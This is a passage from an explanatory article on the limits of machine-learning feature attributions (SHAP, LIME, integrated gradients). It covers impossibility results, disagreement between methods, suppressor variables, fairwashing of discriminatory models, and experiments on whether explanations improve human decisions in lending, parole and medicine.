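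Each version also has a practical weakness. Independent drawing runs the model on customers who cannot exist, such as one who paid late and got no letter. This is harmless in this example, but a more complex model could return almost any prediction for a combination absent from its training data. Conditional drawing avoids such combinations, but the distribution it draws from is hard to estimate when there are many features, because few customers share all the known values.

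Feature attributions also depend on the choice of comparison group. Suppose a model adds one point for a late payment and one for an overdraft, the two are unrelated, and an applicant has both. If 10% of the comparison group paid late and 90% had an overdraft, the late payment gets 0.9 points and the overdraft 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such a result as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value explains more of the applicant's distance from the average. Their reply is reasonable, but a bank could reverse the ranking by choosing a group with the percentages swapped, without changing the model or the applicant's details.

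Other options include filling the gaps from one fixed reference case or from cases with a particular outcome. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants. None was best on every technical measure, and none made fraud analysts more accurate. Variants that concentrated credit on a few features tended to produce attributions that changed more when the input changed slightly.

### The impossibility theorem

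People often take a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero to mean that changing the feature would make no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite researchers on clinical trials who concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. They proved that neither inference is safe for methods with two properties:

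- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the background cases.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a plain sum of one curve per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own curve would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a reference case to the case being explained.

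In a small example of how this problem arises, two models score applicants on income alone, and a higher score is better. Half of the background cases earn £20,000 and half earn £60,000. The applicant being scored earns £40,000. Each model's score changes linearly between the incomes in the table.

| | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at £20,000 | 0 | 80 |
| Score at £40,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
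| Score at £60,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Average score for the background | 40 | 40 |
| **Attribution to income** | **+20** | **+20** |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average, which is 20 for both models. The attribution therefore cannot show that a raise would help the applicant under one model and hurt them under the other. The same problem arises in models with many features because, by linearity, adding separate curves for debt or age does not change the attribution to income.

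Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist in general. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, a sufficiently rich class of models contains a model with both. Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with income. Let *a* be the lowest probability that the rule is right about any rising model in the class, and *b* the lowest probability that it is right about any falling model. The theorem states that

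$$a + b \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with one half for each. The same limit applies to distinguishing a model that responds to a feature from one that ignores it, as when a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis.

The theorem has four conditions. The feature must vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for features with more than a few distinct values. The background must include cases outside the range the user is asking about. The class of models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Finally, the user must rely on the attribution alone, so the theorem does not apply to someone who already knows that the score never falls with income.

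Bilodeau and colleagues also give two results about averages, since *a* and *b* describe the worst model in the class and real training might produce better-behaved ones. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen shapes, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five standard tables of data and three sets of images, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all the tasks. LIME and methods based on the gradient (the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in a feature) did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. Because the experiments used only neural networks, they don't show how SHAP performs on the decision-tree models that many lenders and insurers could use instead.

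Users can still learn some things about a model despite the theorem. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average, so a user who knows the distance can recover the weight. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works with enough queries.

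The number of queries needed depends on how many features vary at once. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, and the user wants to know whether changing the input by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect this about 92% of the time when one feature varies. When ten vary together, detecting it more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. An applicant who asks about one specific change, such as paying off a particular debt, needs only one query.

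### What happens when methods disagree

Many practitioners run more than one method and hope the results match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies who all used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

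They said explanations disagreed when the top features were different, the features were in a different order, or the signs were opposite. Almost none of them compared the raw numbers, since LIME's weights and Shapley values are on different scales. One described seeing bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. This person would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

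To measure how common such conflicts are, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Methods tended to disagree more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and at least as much on neural networks as on simpler logistic regression models. The top five features overlapped more on the COMPAS data, but any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three.

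The methods disagreed more on text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words appeared at the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, because a word ranked third by one method and fourth by the other counts as a disagreement. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked whole regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between two gradient-based methods' rankings of single pixels was almost zero. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image units matters, but the two comparisons also used different methods.

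In a second study, on how people choose between explanations, 25 participants, 12 of whom had also been in the interviews, saw pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS model. They picked SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in 7%. About a third of the reasons participants gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Most of the rest were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The researchers selected pairs with strong disagreement, so the results do not show how often a typical user faces such a conflict.

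Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate. The often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all comes from the first two groups, which make up 12 of these 14 people.

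One participant in this study noticed that the rarely chosen gradient method gave weight only to sensitive features, such as age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. A user who dismissed that explanation as implausible would have missed a reason to check the data for bias.

Explanation methods can disagree even when the software computes each one correctly, because they measure different things. The gradient describes a tiny change, while a Shapley value describes a distance from the average. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more, and the developer can set the amount of disagreement. This could make the model easier to explain, but agreement produced by training is no longer an independent check.

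### Testing methods against known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real model and real data, so researchers have built tests in which they know at least part of the answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced an early example, a set of sanity checks for saliency maps. The checks randomised either the model or its data (Katakam, 2026, *AGOP-IxG*). Replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers destroys what the model has learned, so a map that looks much the same afterwards cannot have been showing it. Haufe and colleagues, citing the 2018 work and later studies, note that saliency maps often resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without any trained model.

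The checks can expose some bad methods, but passing them is not enough to make a method reliable, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. If the maps stay similar when the weights change, the method may still depend partly on the model, since multiplying the gradient by each pixel's brightness reproduces some of the picture's outlines whatever the weights are. Haufe and colleagues object more broadly that this test and others like it compare the explanation with the model alone and take little account of how the features relate to the outcome.

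Kamp and colleagues applied a stricter version of the idea in their test on random strings. They compared six methods on two models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, training each ten times. The bias depended heavily on the combination of method and model. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1, the plain gradient's position bias on strings of 18 different punctuation marks was 0.44 for BERT and 0.05 for ModernBERT. On strings of only full stops and commas, ModernBERT had the higher score, 0.66 against BERT's 0.53. A company therefore can't assume that a method it tested on one model will behave the same way on another.

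Kamp and colleagues also used real texts about topics such as climate change, some of which described causes. Each text had three sentences, and the researchers included all six possible orders, so no position should have had an advantage. Both models, BERT and ModernBERT, detected causal statements almost perfectly. With BERT, the word rated most important still came from the last sentence slightly more often than expected, especially in texts without causal statements. With ModernBERT, integrated gradients sometimes rated punctuation or words such as "the" most important, while LIME applied to BERT mostly gave the top rating to causal verbs.

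Standard faithfulness tests did not detect the bias in the artificial strings. These tests delete the word that a method scores highest, or keep only that word, and measure how much the model's output changes. The output hardly changed for any method because the models had learned nothing, so the most biased method looked no worse than the others. Disagreement between methods was a better sign of bias. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others on position also had the strongest position bias. Kamp and colleagues draw only a cautious conclusion from this, and methods that resembled the others were not clearly the least biased.

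Katakam generated three numerical datasets from known formulas. Each had 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise, so the correct attribution to each of those was zero. The table shows the share of total credit each method gave to noise. Spreading the credit evenly over all the features would give noise 70% to 75%.

| Method | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula | Formula with interactions |
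|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (new method) | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 30% | 46% | 54% |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters out directions in which the model's gradients vary little across the training data. It gave the least credit to noise, but LIME was slightly better at finding the most important features in the linear dataset, and SHAP was very slightly better in the nonlinear one. Katakam also tested the methods on real data about incomes and credit card defaults by removing the features each method ranked highest and retraining the model. All five methods produced similar results. Integrated gradients came first on incomes, where AGOP-IxG came last, and LIME came first on defaults. All the tests used one type of neural network. Katakam works at the consumer finance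 company Credit Karma.

Some of the credit given to noise was probably accurate. Katakam took the correct attributions from the formula that generated the data, but the methods were explaining a trained network, which may have learned something else. On the two harder datasets, the network fitted every training case, including the deliberately noisy labels, but got about 15% of new cases wrong, so it had evidently memorised some noise. A gradient is zero for any feature that a network does not use, so the credit in the last row of the table shows that the network responded to noise features. An attribution that gives those features credit describes the model accurately, and the remedy would be to retrain the network.

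### Why a faithful attribution need not name a cause

A good model can also rely on a feature that has no connection with the outcome, because that feature helps it remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and age is the suppressor.

Suppose the model's score is the reading minus the normal value for the patient's age. The average reading is 142 and the average normal value is 132, so the average score is 10. Two patients each have a reading of 150.

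| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value for that age | 120 | 145 |
| Score | 30 | 5 |
| Attribution to blood pressure | +8 | +8 |
| Attribution to age | +12 | −13 |

The attributions are exact, and each patient's pair adds up to the difference between the score and the average of 10. Age has the larger attribution for both patients. The disease is equally common at every age, and the model uses age only to interpret the reading, but a doctor could easily conclude that being young raises the risk and being old lowers it.

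Conditional drawing does not solve this problem. Age alone does not help predict the disease, so it gets no credit when it is added first, but it does get credit when it is added after the reading, because it changes what the reading means. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both forms of SHAP can all give importance to suppressors. These attributions tend to pass faithfulness tests, because removing the patient's age does make the model's predictions worse.

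Crediting age is reasonable if an engineer wants to know which inputs the model needs, because the model uses age and an explanation that left it out would be unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues object that people also use the same chart to discover risk factors, choose treatments or decide whether a model is fair. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the attribution alone does not show whether the model is exploiting sex or using it to correct another feature for a sex difference unrelated to job performance.

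Some methods give suppressors no importance under stated conditions. One, called Pattern, measures how each feature on its own varies with a linear model's output, and researchers have extended it to nonlinear models. In the example above, the score does not vary with age, so age would get zero. The doctor could use such a method to find which measurements are related to the disease, but the engineer who needs a list of required inputs would get the wrong answer.

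A feature that is related to the outcome may not cause it. A model can predict an illness from one of its symptoms, but treating the symptom would lower the model's score without curing the patient. Janzing and colleagues describe inputs as causes of the model's output, and they explicitly exclude causal relations in the outside world. To learn whether a treatment works, a doctor needs an experiment or well-supported knowledge of how the illness develops, and no attribution method can provide either from the model alone.

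### What attributions can reliably tell a user

The contributions in a complete attribution add up to the difference between one output and the average output for a stated background, which is a set of reference cases. If a bank's chart shows that debt contributed 50 points relative to all approved applicants, the figure has a definite meaning, provided the software computed it accurately. A reader cannot interpret the figure without knowing the background and how the software chose values for features it treated as absent.

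With independent drawing and exact calculation, a nonzero attribution also proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere in the range of cases the software tried. A fraud team that finds a nonzero attribution for a customer's account number therefore has reason to investigate. A zero attribution doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel out, or the feature may have a value for which the model returns its average output. With conditional drawing, even a nonzero attribution doesn't prove that the model responds to the feature, as the reminder letter showed.

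Attributions are useful for finding suspicious features, which the user can then test by changing them and running the model again. For example, if an applicant asks whether a smaller loan would have been approved, an attribution chart could only suggest the answer, but the loan officer can get it by entering the smaller amount.

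## Can an explanation make a discriminatory model look fair?

An explanation can make a discriminatory model look fair even when everything in it is true. Researchers call this fairwashing. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that developers can deliberately build a discriminatory model that passes an audit based on explanations. A company can also mislead people unintentionally by showing them a lot of information that has nothing to do with fairness.

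### True but irrelevant information

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether an explanation can make a discriminatory model look fair. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. The data covered about 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997.

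These predictions were correct for 93.7% of candidates, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been correct for 94.8%. The two sets of predictions differ only for Black men, so the model must have been wrong about most of them.

Correll and colleagues asked 83 people to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. A baseline group of 28 saw nothing else. Another 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others on every feature, and short profiles of three similar past candidates.

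All the information in this selective explanation was correct, but none of it showed how much race and gender mattered to the predictions. The charts covered every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The profiles of past candidates gave their real exam results but not what the model would have predicted for them, so nobody could see from the profiles that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

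People who saw everything agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also trusted the model more than the baseline group did.

The evidence that the extra information made the model seem fairer is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and both other groups rated it at 4.8. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. If the four ratings were unrelated, at least one would show a difference this significant by chance about 13% of the time.

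People who saw only the accuracy statistics already rated the model 4.8 for racial fairness, but agreement with the model rose only among those who also saw the charts and past candidates. Believing the model was fairer therefore does not by itself explain why people followed it more often.

Only 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group, which had the least information, raised a concern about race or gender in their written answers, and fewer did in the other groups. Three of the 83 people partly identified what the predictions depended on, and nobody did so fully. No group saw the model's pass rates by race and gender, so the experiment does not show whether that information would have outweighed the other information people were given.

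### Which charts make bias easier to see

The design of a chart also affects whether people notice discrimination. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw seven explanations from a model that recommended whether to approve a loan. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it favoured men. One of the seven explanations showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

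In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six chart designs. The table shows their average scores, and a higher score means more of the quality measured.

| Design | How it shows the features' influence | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars and a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Stacked arrows with values | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
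| SHAP force plot | One bar in two colours | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | Coloured table of values | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A graph per feature of how the output would change | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model better when the chart stated each feature's contribution than when they had to infer it. This is partly because of how Kaufman and colleagues measured comprehension. They asked which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards approval or refusal, and a list of contributions answers both questions directly. They acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles are not meant to show which feature matters most. They also gave all six designs the same feature ranking and contribution values, so LIME's high score reflects its layout, not how it calculates contributions.

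People who understood the model better tended to trust it less. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, that is about 0.63 points less trust per point of comprehension. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension had almost no relationship with trust, so understanding did not make people suspicious of models in general. People who understood this model were more likely to notice that it discriminated, which gave them good reason to trust it less.

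Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether these relationships were causal. Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. In another experiment, they kept the chart but replaced the model with a fairer one. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44, which are appropriate responses to a fairer model.

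The remaining experiment kept the biased model and changed only the layout. One version was as simple as possible, and the other added a pop-up graph for each feature, showing how the output would change if that feature changed. With the pop-up graphs, perceived bias was 0.27 standard deviations lower and trust was 0.20 standard deviations higher, while comprehension was almost the same. These effects are small, but they came from graphs that were relevant to fairness, unlike most of the material in the bar exam study. A busier chart can therefore make a discriminatory model seem less biased even when the additions are useful.

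### Why a zero for gender does not rule out discrimination

All the charts in the loan study listed sex as a feature. In practice, a chart may omit it, because US law forbids lenders from considering sex when they allocate loans. A model can still discriminate without using sex directly, through a proxy for it.

Suppose a lender's model never uses gender but deducts 20 points from anyone who attended a women's college. If 30% of female applicants and no male applicants attended one, women score 6 points lower on average than men who are otherwise the same. If gender is not an input, the attribution chart has no bar for it. If gender is an input but the model ignores it, an attribution method that draws features independently gives it zero. That zero accurately describes the calculation. To find out whether the model disadvantages women, an auditor has to compare men's and women's scores or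 approval rates, which one applicant's chart does not contain.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice a proxy of this kind. They added an invented gender and university to each applicant in real records from the lending website Prosper. One version of the model used gender directly, while another used the university and counted attendance at a women's college against the applicant. In each round of ten applicants, both versions predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. The 350 participants made their own prediction for each applicant, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction.

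When the model used gender directly, people who saw explanations were more likely to recognise that it was unfair. When it used the applicant's university as a proxy for gender, explanations made no significant difference to how fair people thought it was. The explanations were accurate, because they came from the weights of a simple model, but people did not connect a negative bar for the university with gender. Some adopted the model's negative rating of the university, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

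### Noticing bias does not always make decisions fairer

Goyal and colleagues also measured gender parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. Equal rates give a value of 1, and the model's value was about 0.67. Before participants were told about the bias, those who saw explanations made less equal decisions than those who saw only the predictions, because they accepted fewer women while the rate for men hardly changed. This happened in both the university and gender conditions, even though the explanations in the gender condition had made people more aware of the unfairness.

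Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions that they should challenge. Some participants said they had ignored gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging women tended to predict repayment or stay neutral. Others deferred to the model even after learning that it was biased, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

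Explanations also made participants' predictions more accurate, but the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the biased model was bound to look accurate. In every condition, people working with the model made fairer decisions than the model would have made alone.

Other experiments have found that explanations do not make decisions fairer. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin) studied bidding for rental housing, and Goyal and colleagues report that explanations led its participants to make more unfair decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people used a model to help identify someone's occupation from a short biography. When the explanation highlighted words about gender, they thought the model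 was less fair and overrode it more often.

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by the McCombs School of Business, reports that people overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when explanations highlighted gendered words than when they highlighted words relevant to the job. People were more suspicious of the model, but their overrides were no more accurate, probably because a highlighted "she" suggests that the model may be biased in general but doesn't show whether it is wrong about this person. Goyal and colleagues add that people overrode the model even when this made the outcome less fair.

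A chart could instead show the model's bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The participants did this without help, with a model's advice, and with both the advice and a chart showing how strongly the model was biased by ethnicity, which group it disadvantaged and how much each feature contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated the advice and the charts, and balanced them so that neither favoured a group overall.

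For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between accuracy for Black and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was smallest with the bias chart, and they conclude that the chart made people fairer. But participants made more decisions in that condition, and the average gap shrinks with more decisions even if nobody is biased. With only four candidates from each group, one lucky guess shifts a group's accuracy by 25 points.

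The last column of the table shows the average gap an unbiased person would have if they had a 60% chance of getting each decision right. Participants' actual accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap between races | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| Advice only | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
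| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance alone would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate as chance gaps would. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions could account for the whole pattern, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that these would not matter significantly. The study therefore does not show that bias charts reduce discrimination. Participants did learn something from the charts, since they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time. They found the system harder to use with the chart.

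### Explanations can be less faithful for some groups

An explanation can also make a model look fairer than it is by describing the model less accurately for one group. This can happen when a simple model stands in for a complex one. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved a short result about the size of this effect. Let the approval gap be one group's approval rate minus the other's. Then

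$$\text{gap}_{\text{explanation}} - \text{gap}_{\text{model}} = \bar e_1 - \bar e_0$$

Here *ē*₁ and *ē*₀ are the explanation's average errors for the two groups, where an error is the explanation's output minus the model's. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. A simplified version reproduces every decision about men but wrongly shows an approval for 15% of the women. It therefore shows approvals for 60% of men and 55% of women, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 5. If half the applicants are women, the simplified version still matches the model 92.5% of the time, and an auditor who checked only that overall rate would probably accept it.

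Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often explanations matched the model's outputs for different groups in four datasets. The largest differences arose when LIME explained a neural network. On data about law students, LIME matched the network 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average. On census data about income, the match rate differed by 20.6 points between men and women. In the other two datasets, on deaths in intensive care and on re-offending, the differences were at most 2.4 points. The worst-served group was not always the minority, so an auditor cannot assume which group to check.

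SHAP had no such gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when it used only some features, which is common because short explanations are easier to read. Retraining LIME's simple models to focus on their errors narrowed the gaps on three datasets but did not remove them. Making the underlying model fairer also narrowed the gaps in most cases.

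Dai and colleagues tested six attribution methods on data about credit, students' grades and re-offending. They compared the quality of explanations between two groups in 162 combinations of data, model, method and measure, and found a significant difference in 30 (18.5%). Chance would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. Eleven of the 30 were differences in the number of features with a sizeable attribution, which Dai and colleagues say may reflect a real difference in how the model treats the groups. Without that measure, 19 of 126 comparisons (15%) showed a significant difference.

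SHAP and integrated gradients showed differences most often in these tests. This need not contradict the perfect result for SHAP, because Dai and colleagues measured faithfulness in another way. They made small random changes to every feature outside the explanation's top five and recorded how much the model's output changed. A large change meant the top five had left out something important. Attributions can add up exactly to the output and still rank the features badly by this test.

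Dhaini and colleagues later found that the quality of explanations also differs by gender for language models. Popoola and Sheppard argue that nobody can tell from past records alone whether explanations are fair. If women's explanations mention debt more often, the model may treat women's debt differently from men's, or the women in the records may have more debt. Finding out which is true requires querying the model directly or making assumptions about what causes what. They add that giving both groups the same attributions is not enough if one group is less able to understand or act on them.

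Researchers know much less about whether these gaps harm anyone. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. In the simulation, larger gaps in faithfulness led to larger gaps in decision accuracy between men and women. They estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 law school applications a year could get the wrong decision because of unfair explanations. But they took the officer's chances of a correct decision from earlier experiments on a different task, and they assumed that better explanations lead to better decisions. The estimate depends on these assumptions, and they say studies with real users need to test them.

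### When explanations do help people find bias

People find discrimination most easily when the model uses a protected feature directly and the chart shows it. The loan studies by Goyal and colleagues and by Kaufman and colleagues both support this. But people may react more to the feature's name than to its effect. Some of Kaufman and colleagues' participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among the listed features. They probably wouldn't suspect a model that used a proxy, even though it could treat women much worse.

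In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) showed more than 160 online workers four styles of explanation. Some styles were better at exposing a problem with the whole model, while others, such as showing the outcomes of similar people, were better at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. Descriptions of how each feature influenced the decision tended to make people more confident that the model was fair. People's existing views about algorithms also affected their judgments.

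Comparing a model's scores for a man and a woman who are otherwise identical can expose direct discrimination without anyone having to interpret attributions. But it would miss the discrimination in the model that penalises women's colleges, because that model would give both applicants the same score.

People are also less likely to see bias in a model that suits them. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants whether the model would probably give them a loan, and whether a refusal would be correct. Participants who expected a loan, or thought a refusal would be correct, perceived 0.98 standard deviations less bias and trusted the model more. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the model may have been more optimistic about their chances. Even so, the difference in perceived bias is several times larger than the effect of any change to the charts.

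When a model discriminates through a proxy, people need information that the chart does not contain. In the second round of their experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model's acceptance rate for women was about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US anti-discrimination guidance uses as a warning sign. They also told some participants which universities had mostly female students. Participants who saw explanations of the model that used universities became more aware of the unfairness and made more equal decisions. Those who saw no explanations became more aware when they learned about both the bias and the universities, but their decisions did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants knew the model was biased but could not tell which predictions to overturn.

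The improvement mostly undid the harm the explanations had caused. People who had explanations and the information about bias did not make significantly more equal decisions than people who had neither. Providing that information requires first comparing the outcomes for men and women. A lender that has done this can try to repair the model, but a company that can use another firm's model but not change it may have to rely on its staff to correct the bias case by case.

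## Do explanations improve decisions, or only confidence in them?

People who see a model's prediction and an explanation usually decide more accurately than people working alone, but most of the improvement comes from the prediction. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare three conditions: people working alone, with the prediction, and with both.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They got 82.5% right without help, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% when a saliency map accompanied each prediction. Predictions alone therefore accounted for 5.2 of the six percentage points gained, and the further improvement with saliency maps was not statistically significant. The surgeons also went through the conditions in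 that order, so practice may explain some of that further improvement. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, predictions alone similarly helped ten sonographers estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced, cutting their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days.

Some studies don't test the model's prediction without an explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read scans first without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But the heatmaps showed where the model had found something suspicious, so the radiologists received the model's opinion and its explanation at the same time. They were also reading the scans for the second time. The study therefore provides little evidence about what the explanation contributed.

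### Why averages can hide a loss

An explanation may simply make people follow the model more often. Suppose it has that effect on a bank's loan officers:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' accuracy when the model is right | 85% | 95% |
| Officers' accuracy when the model is wrong | 40% | 10% |
| **Overall, if the model is right 80% of the time** | **76%** | **78%** |
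| **Overall, if the model is right 60% of the time** | **67%** | **61%** |

With the better model, the explanation raises the officers' accuracy by two points, even though they now catch only one in ten of the model's errors, down from four in ten. With the weaker model, the same explanation lowers their accuracy by six points. Researchers call following a wrong prediction overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. Average accuracy combines the two and can make an explanation look successful even when it increases overreliance, so a good experiment reports the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong.

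### The average gain over a prediction alone

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people chose the right answer in classification tasks. Haag expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be averaged.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
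|---|---|---|
| Explained prediction against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.09 means that an average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of the people who had only predictions, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. "Risk of bias" refers to weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported a study, such as unclear random assignment, not to bias in the models. The weaker studies reported larger benefits. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly from one another.

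Haag's average combines cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so an average near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the prediction is correct and do harm when it is wrong. Haag could not test whether the effect depends on the model's accuracy, because too few studies reported suitable figures. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, a design many medical trials use, because practice carries over from one condition to the next.

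*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, but it agrees with Haag's analysis that nobody can assume a benefit.

### Fraud reviewers became surer but no more accurate

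In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reported an experiment in which 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. Five were professional fraud analysts, and about half of all participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning as high. The cases came from a real card-fraud detection system and four public datasets on topics such as credit and pregnancy risks.

For each case, participants saw a risk score and could look up the underlying data. Except in the control condition, they also saw the four largest Shapley values and the reason codes. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The conditions with explanations used the same screen design and differed only in which of the eight Shapley variants produced the values.

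The table compares each variant with the control. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means higher accuracy or confidence. The 95% intervals, in brackets, are calculated from the standard errors that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| The feature's average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
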